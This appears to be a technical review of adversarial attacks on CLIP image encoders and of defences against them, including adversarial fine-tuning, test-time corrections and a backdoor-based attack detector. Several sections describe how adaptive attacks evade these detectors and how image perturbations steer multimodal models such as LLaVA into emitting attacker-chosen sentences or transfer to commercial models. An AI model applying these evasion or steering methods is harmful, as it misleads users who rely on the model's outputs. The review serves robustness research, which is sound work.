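The speeds in the null space were small but not zero, though the linear formula predicts zero. Some of this comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the rest from curvature. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) reports measurements of such directions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At the smallest step sizes, the response was about as large as the rounding error, so the researchers kept a measurement only if its square was more than three times their estimate of the rounding noise.

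### Why random noise is harmless where a chosen change is not

The same formula explains why noise rarely changes a label. Take a choice between two classes with text embeddings $t_0$ and $t_1$. The model chooses $t_0$ if the margin

$$m=f(x)\cdot(t_0-t_1)$$

is positive. (The logit scale multiplies everything equally and can be ignored here.) When the pixels change by Δx, the margin changes by

$$g\cdot\Delta x,\qquad g=J^{\top}(t_0-t_1)$$

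Here g is a single direction in pixel space, the one in which this particular margin changes fastest. The most economical way to bring the margin to zero is to step straight against g. The length of that step is

$$r=\frac{m}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

and any smaller change leaves the label as it was.

Now replace this chosen step by random noise, with an independent Gaussian amount of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Salman and colleagues worked out what the linear formula implies in this case. The margin shifts by a random amount that is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$. To compare it fairly with the chosen step, the noise should have the same total length. The total length of the noise is very nearly $\sigma\sqrt{N}$, with N = 150,528, so σ has to be $r/\sqrt{N}$. The standard deviation of the shift is then

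$$\sigma\lVert g\rVert=\frac{r\,\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{N}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx\frac{m}{388}$$

The chosen step removes the whole margin. Noise of the same length typically changes the margin by about a quarter of one percent, and half the time the change increases it. To flip the label, the noise would have to land 388 standard deviations from its mean, which is effectively impossible.

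Noise rarely changes the label even when it is much longer than the chosen step. At 100 times the step's length, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.26 of the margin, and the label flips about once in 20,000 tries. The standard deviation doesn't reach the margin until the noise is 388 times as long as the step, and the label then flips 16% of the time.

The idea is older than CLIP. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, where random noise has to be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change to alter the label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the square-root rule for linear classifiers and extended it to nonlinear ones whose decision boundary is flat enough. Their proof requires a boundary so flat that, for an image of ImageBind's size,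 a ball with a radius more than 30 million times the distance r can touch it from either side without crossing it. Real networks may not meet this condition, but Fawzi and colleagues found that the rule still predicted the behaviour of the image classifiers they tested very accurately.

They also considered changes that are partly random. Suppose somebody can choose the most harmful change, but only from within a randomly selected 1% of the dimensions. By the square-root rule, that change needs to be only $\sqrt{100}=10$ times as long as one chosen from all the dimensions. Even this limited choice removes most of the protection that randomness provides, so the harmlessness of random noise is weak evidence that disturbances with some structure are harmless.

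### Where the linear explanation runs out

The derivation fits the unaltered photographs, most of which kept their labels in noise far larger than the change that makes a match, but it fits the altered ones badly. Noise of 0.03 removed the false label from most of the matched parachutes, though it was only about two to seven times as long as the change that had produced a typical match (depending on which pixel scale the paper uses). Since the embedding moves 100 times more slowly in random directions, this noise should have moved it only 2% to 7% as far as the match did, which is hardly enough to bring the parachute label back.

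So the speeds near a matched image must be different from those near the original. Salman and colleagues found very different singular values at the two points and suggest that this may be the cause, but they leave the mechanism open. Islam and colleagues observed the difference directly in CLIP's embeddings by adding noise to the images. The embeddings of altered images moved further than those of the originals, and with a suitable threshold they could tell the two apart with 96% accuracy. But the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.00001. Saving a picture in an ordinary file causes rounding errors at least a hundred times larger, so it's unclear whether the test would work on altered images saved that way.

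*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) gives the opposite account, in which attacked images are "falsely stable": small random noise changes their embeddings less than it changes those of clean images. The proposed explanation is that an attack follows the directions of steepest response and ends in a place where random noise has little effect, because the noise has only a tiny component along those directions.

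Both accounts may be right about their own images. The attack in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* pushes an image away from its correct label in a limited number of steps and within a fixed budget. Embedding matching has no budget and takes thousands of steps towards one exact point, so it plausibly ends in a much narrower spot. Either way, sensitivity to noise is not a reliable sign of tampering, because tampered images can be more or less sensitive than untampered ones, depending on how the tampering was done.

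### Ignoring a difference is not always a fault

The null space contains 149,504 directions in which a picture can change without changing its embedding, and Salman and colleagues see "harmful overgeneralization" in some of this insensitivity. The number is the 150,528 values in the picture minus the 1,024 in the embedding. Any smooth map between spaces of these sizes has at least as many such directions, even one that matched people's judgments of every picture ever taken. A good classifier has to ignore many details, such as the exact position of every leaf behind a parachute. Having this many directions would be a defect only if moving along them changed what people see in the picture.

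The measured speeds don't settle that, because Salman and colleagues tested 10,000 random directions in the null space, and a random direction there looks like static. Adding it to a photograph of a vase makes the photograph grainy, but a person still sees a vase, and the model's output doesn't change in any important way either.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues drew the distinction between harmless and harmful invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They call a change to an image "semantic" if it changes the class a person would assign, and a "nuisance" if it doesn't. A classifier is too sensitive if its output changes under a nuisance, and too invariant if its output stays the same under a semantic change.

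Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. Ordinary networks discard information at many stages, but this one keeps everything until the end, where it splits its output into 1,000 class scores and a long remainder that it doesn't use for classification. They combined the class scores from one ImageNet picture with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second one, yet the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's accuracy was otherwise ordinary, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet against 24.7% for a ResNet-50. The team got similar but only approximate results from a standard ResNet-152 by gradient descent on the pixels, which is embedding matching applied to class scores.

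They blame the training objective. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class, but not for using the rest of the evidence. In one experiment, they added a single pixel to each handwritten digit in a training set, placing it where its position indicated the correct label. A ResNet learned to classify these images without error, but got 74% of the digits wrong when they removed the pixel. A modified loss, which penalises class information left in the part of the network's output that isn't used for classification, cut the error of their reversible network on the same test from 57% to 35%.

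CLIP's matching loss is also a cross-entropy, so by the same argument it should not reward the encoder for recording a visible difference that never helps to tell one caption from the rest. However, Jacobsen and colleagues did not test a model of this type, and matching an image to a caption usually requires more detail than assigning it a class name.

### Is the zebra-vase too sensitive or too invariant?

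The altered photograph of the vase shows that CLIP can be both too sensitive and too invariant. It is too sensitive because a change that people can't see moved the vase photograph's embedding to "zebra". It is too invariant because the altered photograph has nearly the same embedding as the photograph of the zebra, though anyone can tell the two apart. Jacobsen and colleagues make this point about unrestricted changes in general.

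In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues started from a photograph of a goose and moved it step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the change that would have altered a ResNet-50's confidence in "goose", and added a small correction to keep that confidence up. The network still classified the image as a goose with high confidence at every step, even when it had become a picture that people would call a dog. The same happened for every pairing of five photographs from different classes, including a meerkat and a cleaver.

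Usually, every picture on the straight line between the starting and final pictures also kept the label, so the regions with one label extend through image space in long spikes. Confidence collapses just past the end of a spike.

This experiment comes closer to showing harmful unchanging directions than random static does, because the path leads from one animal to another. But the final picture is a terrier with a faint pattern added, which an attack on a photograph of a terrier would also produce. Balasubramanian and colleagues also held only the confidence in one class constant, which rules out a single direction at each step. Keeping CLIP's whole embedding constant would rule out up to 1,024. Almost all directions would remain, so a similar path may well exist for CLIP, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

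*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) objects to counting such cases when there is no limit on how much the image may change. Without a limit, they are trivial to find in a classifier's labels. If a model mistakes a handwritten 8 for a 3, that 8 is an "invariance failure" of every 3 the model labels correctly. By this standard, the vase labelled zebra is an ordinary misclassification. Showing that CLIP misses a difference, and not only that its output is easy to manipulate, requires either a small change that people notice or a pair of pictures that nobody has optimised.

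### Less sensitive can mean more blind

Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that people notice in images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had trained strongly robust models. Their program searched for the smallest edit that would turn one digit into another, and 40 people labelled the results. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Changing about 25 pixels was enough in 55 of 100 cases. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the full range, the program succeeded in 37% of cases and a researcher editing by hand in 88%.

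They then gave the successful edits to classifiers. On the edits that changed few pixels, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, and five networks designed to resist small changes agreed 27% to 58% of the time. The defended networks kept giving the old digit as their answer after people had started to see a new one. One defence came with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test set would be correct and stay the same under any change of up to 0.4. The proof was valid, but on the hand-made edits, which stayed within that limit, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time because it kept its original answer when the right answer had changed.

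Unrelated pictures can get the same label because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of what people see. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the pixels by a certain distance, yet random noise of the same size is invisible. If a model keeps the same label for every change up to that size, it will label the pineapple a goldfinch. If its limit is lower, some larger but meaningless change may still alter the label. No single limit avoids both errors, and avoiding them for all pictures would require a distance measure that already accounts for what each picture shows.

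The MNIST result concerns final labels, so it doesn't show that making CLIP less sensitive to small changes must make it more blind to differences that people see. Tramèr and colleagues note that Logan Engstrom and others had found the opposite for the internal representations of robust networks. Pairs of pictures that people would label differently but that had nearly the same representation were hard to find in those networks and easy to find in ordinary ones. CLIP's embedding is also an internal representation, so training it to resist small changes could reduce both problems, at least as long as the changes it learns to ignore are too small to matter to people.

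## How little change is enough, and whether CLIP can be repaired

Embedding matching puts no limit on how far a pixel may change, so its success doesn't show how small a change is enough. To measure that, researchers usually limit the size of the change, search for the most harmful change within that limit, and count the images that CLIP still labels correctly. Unmodified CLIP labels almost none correctly, even when no pixel value may change by more than one level out of 255. Training on attacked images restores some of the lost accuracy but lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Researchers have reported much better results for several defences that don't change CLIP's weights, but most of the gain disappears when the attacker takes the defence into account.

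### An attack with a budget

In the standard test the attacker has the model's weights, the list of classes and the correct label y of each picture x. Access to the weights and gradients makes this a white-box attack. The attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log p(y\mid x+\delta)$$

where p is the probability that CLIP gives to the correct label, and the condition under the maximum means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The loss is zero when CLIP is certain of the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability falls. Unlike embedding matching, this search has no target, and any wrong label will do.

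Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a network of this size. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

The step uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, so every value moves by the same small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original picture. Most tests repeat this 10 to 100 times.

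Using only the sign suits this kind of budget. Let g again be the direction in pixel space along which the margin between two classes changes fastest. According to the linear formula, the most harmful change within the budget moves every pixel value by the full ε against g, which reduces the margin by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

Each pixel value contributes very little, but all 150,528 small pushes work in the same direction.

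If PGD fails to change a label, a better search may still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness, and it means little unless the attack is named. Two common alternatives to plain PGD are CW (Carlini and Wagner) and AutoAttack. CW uses a different loss, while AutoAttack combines several attacks and sets step sizes automatically.

### What is left of CLIP's accuracy

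*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 against the first two attacks in AutoAttack. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/32 results below at 1/255 come from *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), and the one at 4/255 comes from *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025).

| Model | Images | Attack | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
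|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | PGD, 10 steps | 1/255 | 63.9% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | mean of 16 datasets | PGD, 10 steps | 1/255 | 63.6% | 1.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | mean of 16 datasets | PGD, 100 steps | 1/255 | 64.5% | 3.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | mean of 16 datasets | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | mean of 13 datasets | PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 62.6% | 0.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | AutoAttack (two attacks) | 2/255 | 74.9% | 0.0% |
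| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | AutoAttack (two attacks) | 4/255 | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | mean of 13 other datasets | AutoAttack (two attacks) | 4/255 | 73.1% | 0.0% |

A budget of 1/255 is the smallest an ordinary image file allows, because each stored value either stays the same or moves by one level. Embedding matching made larger changes. Schlarmann and colleagues consider changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible and think a user paying close attention might notice 4/255, though they didn't test this on observers.

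Few labels survive at 1/255, and how many depends heavily on the attack. On STL-10, a set of ten easy classes, the ViT-B/32 kept 23.6% of its labels under PGD but only 3.2% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack average is a little uncertain, because Lu and colleagues give it as 0.51% in one table and 5.58% in another.

Robust accuracy can also fall far below guessing. On PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes, CLIP scores 52%, hardly better than chance. Under attack it scores about 0.1%, because the attacker knows the right answer and steers the model away from it.

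### More certain when wrong

If attacked images received hesitant labels, a user could discard anything below some level of confidence. Lu and colleagues found that this wouldn't work. They measured CLIP's uncertainty by the entropy of its class probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

which is zero when one class gets everything and highest when all classes get the same. One would expect attacks to raise it. On most of their 16 datasets it fell, under PGD, CW and AutoAttack alike, so CLIP was typically more certain of its wrong labels than it had been of its labels for the clean pictures.

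This is unsurprising because the attacker's loss continues to grow after the label changes, so the search keeps pushing the correct class down and some other class ends up far ahead. The logit scale then magnifies the lead. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 0.01 in cosine similarity on a clean photograph. At a logit scale of 100, CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 73%. If the attack ends with "dog" ahead by 0.05, CLIP gives "dog" 99.3%. A filter that accepted only labels above 95% would reject the clean photograph and accept the attacked one.

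Other signals in the embedding may be more useful. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared images with ten sentences such as "An image with corrupted pixels" and used the similarities to detect attacks, most of them with budgets of 8/255. But these attacks targeted classifiers other than CLIP. Someone attacking CLIP could add the ten similarities to the loss and keep them at normal levels.

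### Training on attacked images

The most direct repair is adversarial fine-tuning, which continues CLIP's training on images that an attack has just altered. The first such method for CLIP was TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It adjusts the image encoder φ to minimise

$$\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert z-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_{y_i})}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_k)}}$$

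as Schlarmann and colleagues write it. The inner maximum is the attack. For each training image $x_i$, PGD finds the altered version z that the current encoder handles worst, and the outer step changes the weights so that even this version lies close to the text embedding $t_{y_i}$ of its correct class. The text encoder stays as it was.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with this loss. It uses only the classes in the fine-tuning set, so training can move image embeddings relative to any other text. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embedding, so the length can drift during training. This drift doesn't affect zero-shot labels, but it can affect some multimodal language models, which take the embedding without rescaling it.

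Their own method, FARE, drops the labels and the text. It minimises

$$\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert z-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original, frozen encoder. The attack pushes the new embedding of the altered picture as far as it can from the old embedding of the clean one, and training pulls it back. If this loss reached zero at some budget, embedding matching within that budget would be impossible, because every picture in reach would keep the embedding of the original. The clean picture is among those in reach, so its embedding would stay the same too, and systems built on CLIP could use the new encoder without retraining.

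They also prove that if an embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2d divided by the embedding's length. This protection is weak when two classes have close similarities. In the earlier example of a 98% "cat", the similarities differ by only 0.04, so the bound guarantees that the label stays the same only if the embedding moves by less than 1% of its length.

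Both methods take much less compute than CLIP's original training. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They made one version of each encoder with a budget of 2/255 and one with 4/255, and tested them on ImageNet and on 13 datasets not used in the fine-tuning. In each cell below, the first figure is for ImageNet and the second is the mean of the other 13.

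| ViT-L/14 encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% / 73.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% / 60.0% | 62.3% / 43.6% | 37.3% / 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% / 67.0% | 46.1% / 43.1% | 16.6% / 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% / 54.2% | 60.6% / 42.3% | 44.3% / 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% / 61.1% | 52.4% / 45.9% | 33.3% / 32.4% |

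So CLIP can be partly repaired. TeCoA looks better on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's labels, which also raised its accuracy on unaltered images there. On the other datasets, FARE loses much less of that accuracy. Trained at 4/255, TeCoA cut CLIP's accuracy on car models from 77.9% to 37.9%, while FARE cut it to 63.8%. Both did badly on satellite photographs, where FARE cut accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%.

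FARE's half-point lead in the last column depends on PCAM. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack at both budgets. A model that gave the same answer for every image would score about the same, and it would be useless even though no attack could change its answer. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%. FARE's advantage over TeCoA is its clean accuracy.

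Fine-tuning also helped LLaVA, an open multimodal language model that uses CLIP's ViT-L/14. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make it output exact sentences of their choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks, by changing the picture. With the original encoder they succeeded on all 150 combinations of six sentences and 25 images, at either budget. With an encoder fine-tuned at 4/255 they never succeeded. The search took 10,000 steps, and with 500 it was much less successful even on the original model, so a hastier test would have overstated LLaVA's safety. Attacks that only try to spoil the caption still do damage. On COCO photographs, LLaVA with FARE's 4/255 encoder scored 102 on clean images and 41 under attack on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people. (With the original encoder the scores were 115.5 and 3.1.)

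### Fine-tuning since FARE

Later methods mostly add terms to TeCoA's loss to preserve more of what CLIP had learned. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) focuses on the images that the attack affects most. One of its terms compares the new model's class probabilities for the attacked image with the original model's probabilities for the clean one, and multiplies the difference by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class under attack. An image whose correct class has dropped to 10% therefore gets nine times the weight of one still at 90%.

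Another term in Naghavian and Tavassolipour's loss keeps the new encoder's embedding of the attacked picture close to the original encoder's embedding of it. This seems counterproductive at the start of training, because the attack fools the original encoder. FARE avoids this by using the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture instead. Naghavian and Tavassolipour still report higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than two other recent methods, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR, while using less memory.

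Lu and colleagues designed theirs, called UCAT, to repair the false confidence as well. A loss that compares softmax probabilities can't detect a change that lowers all the similarities by the same amount. UCAT instead gives each class an amount of "evidence",

$$\alpha_k=\exp\!\left(\frac{v\cdot t_k+1}{0.07}\right)$$

which grows with the similarity itself. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities, and the distribution is more concentrated when the total evidence is larger. UCAT penalises the difference between the distributions for the attacked and the clean picture, on top of TeCoA's loss.

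Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 by each method on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes, at a budget of 1/255. These are the means over 16 datasets:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| TeCoA | 43.8% | 29.9% | 28.7% |
| FARE | 53.0% | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.7% | 31.6% | 17.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.9% | 31.6% | 30.5% |
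| UCAT | 54.2% | 32.2% | 30.6% |

UCAT beats TeCoA by ten points in clean accuracy but by only two in robust accuracy. PMG-AFT would look as good as the other methods if PGD were the only test.

FARE's 2.3% reflects the training set more than the method. When Lu and colleagues trained on the full ImageNet instead, TeCoA, FARE and UCAT scored within about two points of one another, between 37% and 40% under the strong attacks. Su and Balogh also compared their defence with a FARE model trained on Tiny ImageNet, which scored 4.1%, and concluded that defences applied when the model is used are superior. A FARE model trained on ImageNet would have been harder to beat.

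*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the newest of these methods, which beats seven earlier ones, including FARE, in clean accuracy on most of the datasets in its comparison. This fits the general trend, in which such methods have recovered more of the lost clean accuracy than of the lost robustness.

### Pushing the image away from its embedding

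A test-time defence avoids retraining by correcting each input as it arrives. The best known for CLIP is TTC (test-time counterattacks), from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. It relies on what the paper calls "false stability", meaning that the embeddings of attacked images move unusually little under small random noise. TTC adds noise of up to 4/255 and measures how far the embedding moves. If it moves by at least 20% of its length, TTC treats the picture as clean and classifies the noisy copy. Otherwise it uses PGD as a defence, normally for two steps, changing the picture to move its embedding as far as possible from its current position.

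Su and Balogh object that moving away from a wrong embedding does not necessarily lead back to the right one. TTC has no information about the original direction.

Su and Balogh found that TTC labelled 16.5% of images correctly under ordinary PGD at 4/255, across six datasets. They then tried an attack that TTC's developers had proposed, in which the attacker looks for a picture whose embedding hardly moves when TTC perturbs the picture. Robust accuracy fell to 1.3%. Wang and colleagues got a similar result without using any special knowledge of the defence. When they replaced PGD with AutoAttack at 4/255, TTC's accuracy was between 0.0% and 0.6% on each of four groups of datasets.

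### A defence that scored higher under attack

ATAC, Su and Balogh's own method, does estimate a direction. It makes five altered views of the picture, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees to either side, and embeds them all. Turning a picture tends to weaken an attack that someone optimised for the upright version, so the views of an attacked picture should all differ from it in a similar direction. For a clean picture the differences should be scattered. ATAC measures the agreement by the average cosine similarity between each difference and their mean. Above 0.85 it moves the embedding by seven times the mean difference. (As printed, the formula moves it away from the altered views, which looks like a slip of sign, given that the text describes a recovery.)

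With a ViT-B/32 and PGD at 4/255, ATAC labelled 80.9% of attacked images correctly, averaged over 13 datasets. On clean images it scored 60.2%, while undefended CLIP scored 62.6%. A defence that only undid the attack could score no more than 62.6% on the attacked images, so at least 18 of ATAC's 81 percentage points must come from images that CLIP mislabels even when clean. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the figure is at least 29 points.

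The extra accuracy comes from the attack, which uses the correct label and in effect reveals it to the defence. If CLIP mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog, the standard attack still pushes the embedding away from "cat". ATAC detects the push and reverses it several times over, which can move the embedding into the "cat" region for the first time.

Su and Balogh suspected this and tested it on six datasets, where ATAC averaged 81.4% under the standard attack:

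| Attack on ATAC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 81.4% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD that stops once the label is wrong | 54.1% |
| PGD that ignores labels and only moves the embedding | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 35.4% |

ATAC's accuracy rose when the attack could change every pixel value by up to half the full range, which would ruin the picture for a person. It fell when the attack made less use of the correct label. The last three results still compare well with other test-time defences, so ATAC does more than recover the correct label from the attack.

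*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) calls the same artefact "label leakage" and proposes to avoid it by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP labels correctly. The paper re-evaluates two other correction methods, AOM and Defend-CLIP, under this rule and finds that the usual procedure can lift robust accuracy above CLIP's clean accuracy.

Su and Balogh also attacked ATAC with full knowledge of its views, threshold and step size. Their more successful attack made the differences between the views agree, so that ATAC would apply its correction, while maximising the loss of the whole process, including the correction. ATAC's average accuracy fell from 76.67% to 7.21% (the six individual results average 79.7% and 7.7%). They call the remaining accuracy nontrivial, and it is better than TTC's 1.3%. But the attack took two thirds of a second per image, which would deter few people.

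### Projecting onto the class descriptions

*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents COLA, a method based on the idea that an attack pushes the image embedding in directions unrelated to the class texts. COLA collects the embeddings of many descriptions of each class, finds the main directions among them, and projects the embeddings of several crops and flips of the image onto the subspace these directions span. It then compares these views with each class's descriptions using optimal transport, which matches two weighted sets so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. COLA picks the class with the smallest total distance.

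On ImageNet, COLA labelled 50.0% of images correctly under the PGD attack, compared with 40.0% for TTC and 1.1% for undefended CLIP. Under the CW attack, COLA labelled 42.3% correctly. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 62.8%, slightly above CLIP's own.

The projection is unlikely to be the reason. If a class embedding t lies in the subspace, projecting the image embedding v onto that subspace leaves their dot product unchanged:

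$$t\cdot\Pi(v)=\Pi(t)\cdot v=t\cdot v$$

Rescaling the projected embedding to length one multiplies every class's similarity by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. An attack succeeds by changing these similarities, and the part of the change that does so lies inside the subspace, where the projection keeps it. The projection can affect the label only through the minor text directions that COLA leaves out. Most of COLA's benefit probably comes from the crops and flips, which the attacker hadn't prepared for.

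An attacker who knew about COLA could optimise the attack over the same crops and flips and through the projection. Zhu and colleagues' main results are for ordinary PGD and CW attacks on the classification loss, so they don't cover this case. TTC and ATAC did worse against attackers who knew about them, which is a reason to treat the 50% as provisional.

### A backdoor planted by the defender

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden link between a trigger and a response, which an attacker normally plants during training. Wang and colleagues instead plant one to detect attacks on CLIP. Their method, published in September 2026, works only if attacks shift CLIP's internal activations in a common direction, regardless of the picture or its class.

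They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures and averaged the shift at one layer in the middle of the image encoder. From this average they kept the part that lies in directions ordinary pictures hardly use, which gave them a trigger direction t. They chose an output direction y in a similar way, starting from an arbitrary phrase such as "a white teapot", and added a small matrix to the layer's weights:

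$$W'=W+\frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\lVert t\rVert^2}$$

An activation along t now produces an extra output along y, and activations at right angles to t pass through as before. The defence flags a picture when the output along y is large. It then changes the picture by up to 4/255, taking two steps away from the picture's current embedding, as in TTC, and one step towards the activations typical of clean pictures.

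At 1/255 under PGD, this raised the robust accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 1.0% to 52.3%, averaged over 16 datasets, while clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. On photographs of aircraft, robust accuracy (22.4%) came out above clean accuracy (20.7%), so some label leakage may be at work here too. The same paper compares several defences at 4/255. These are its results for six datasets of general objects:

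| Defence | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 73.3% | 14.7% | 0.6% |
| R-TPT (tunes the text prompt for each image) | 78.5% | 36.2% | 28.4% |
| Low-pass filter (removes fine detail) | 78.6% | 37.4% | 30.8% |
| Backdoor probe | 76.9% | 57.2% | 35.3% |

On the other three groups of datasets, R-TPT did better than the probe under AutoAttack, for instance scoring 42.8% against 17.4% on sets of pets, flowers, food and cars, but it takes nearly six times as long per image. A plain filter also does well, which suggests that much of what these defences remove is fine-grained noise that the attacker had no reason to protect. Zhang and colleagues overcame JPEG compression by including it in their optimisation, and an attacker should be able to do the same with a filter.

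Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows of the probe. The attack maximised the loss of the edited model while avoiding the alarm, and it reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%. That is a much smaller drop than for TTC and ATAC, but the test was also milder. It used ten steps at 1/255 and targeted the alarm without optimising through the correction that follows. The correction accounts for most of the robust accuracy. Without its two steps away from the current embedding, which are taken from TTC, the average was 22.3% instead of 52.3%. An attack through the whole process, like the one on ATAC, would be more informative.

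### Changes that carry over to other models

All these attacks need the gradients of the model they target. An attacker who lacks them can compute the change on another model, and it carries over quite reliably when the two models share an encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues altered pictures at 4/255 to spoil the captions of OpenFlamingo, another multimodal model built on CLIP's ViT-L/14, and then gave them to LLaVA. Although the two use different language models and connect them to the encoder in different ways, LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Pictures altered to attack LLaVA itself lowered its score to 3.1 and OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3.

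The same pictures did little harm once LLaVA used a fine-tuned encoder. With FARE's 2/255 version, LLaVA scored 115.9, as high as with the original encoder on clean images. This shows that changing the encoder's weights is enough to stop pictures made for the old one, but not that the new encoder can withstand an attack made for it. Under such an attack, LLaVA scored 31.

Attackers of commercial models don't know the encoder and usually allow a larger change to the image. M-Attack computes its changes on openly available CLIP-type encoders and tries to make a closed model describe the content of a different picture. The title of its 2025 paper gives a success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. So changes computed on CLIP-type encoders can mislead commercial systems, though these models date from 2024 and 2025 and the figure may not hold for those in use now.

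Wang and colleagues attacked LLaVA using M-Attack's usual budget of 16/255, four times the largest budget in most tests of CLIP. On a scale where the undefended model's captions for clean pictures score 100, its captions for the attacked pictures scored 21.1. TTC raised this score to 23.8, and the backdoor probe raised it to 24.6.

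## Compression, resizing and camera type as unseen influences

Saving a photograph as a JPEG, resizing it or taking it with another camera changes the pixels, often in ways people can't see. These changes can move the image's embedding even when nobody is trying to mislead the model. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 image encoders record such changes and whether the traces interfere with recognising the subject. CLIP-type encoders record them clearly. The interference can be large, but mainly in collections where images of the same subject differ in processing or camera type while images of other subjects match.

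Of the 47 encoders, 24 are contrastive vision-language models, which learned from images paired with text. They include OpenAI's CLIP models, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Another 11 learned from ImageNet's class labels, and the other 12, including DINOv2, learned from images alone.

### Reading the processing from the embedding

Ramos and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, and made several versions of each.

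| Property | Versions | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | None and two strengths | 33.3% |
| Resizing | Original, half or double the width and height | 33.3% |
| Interpolation | Four ways of computing the new pixels when the size changes by up to 20% | 25% |

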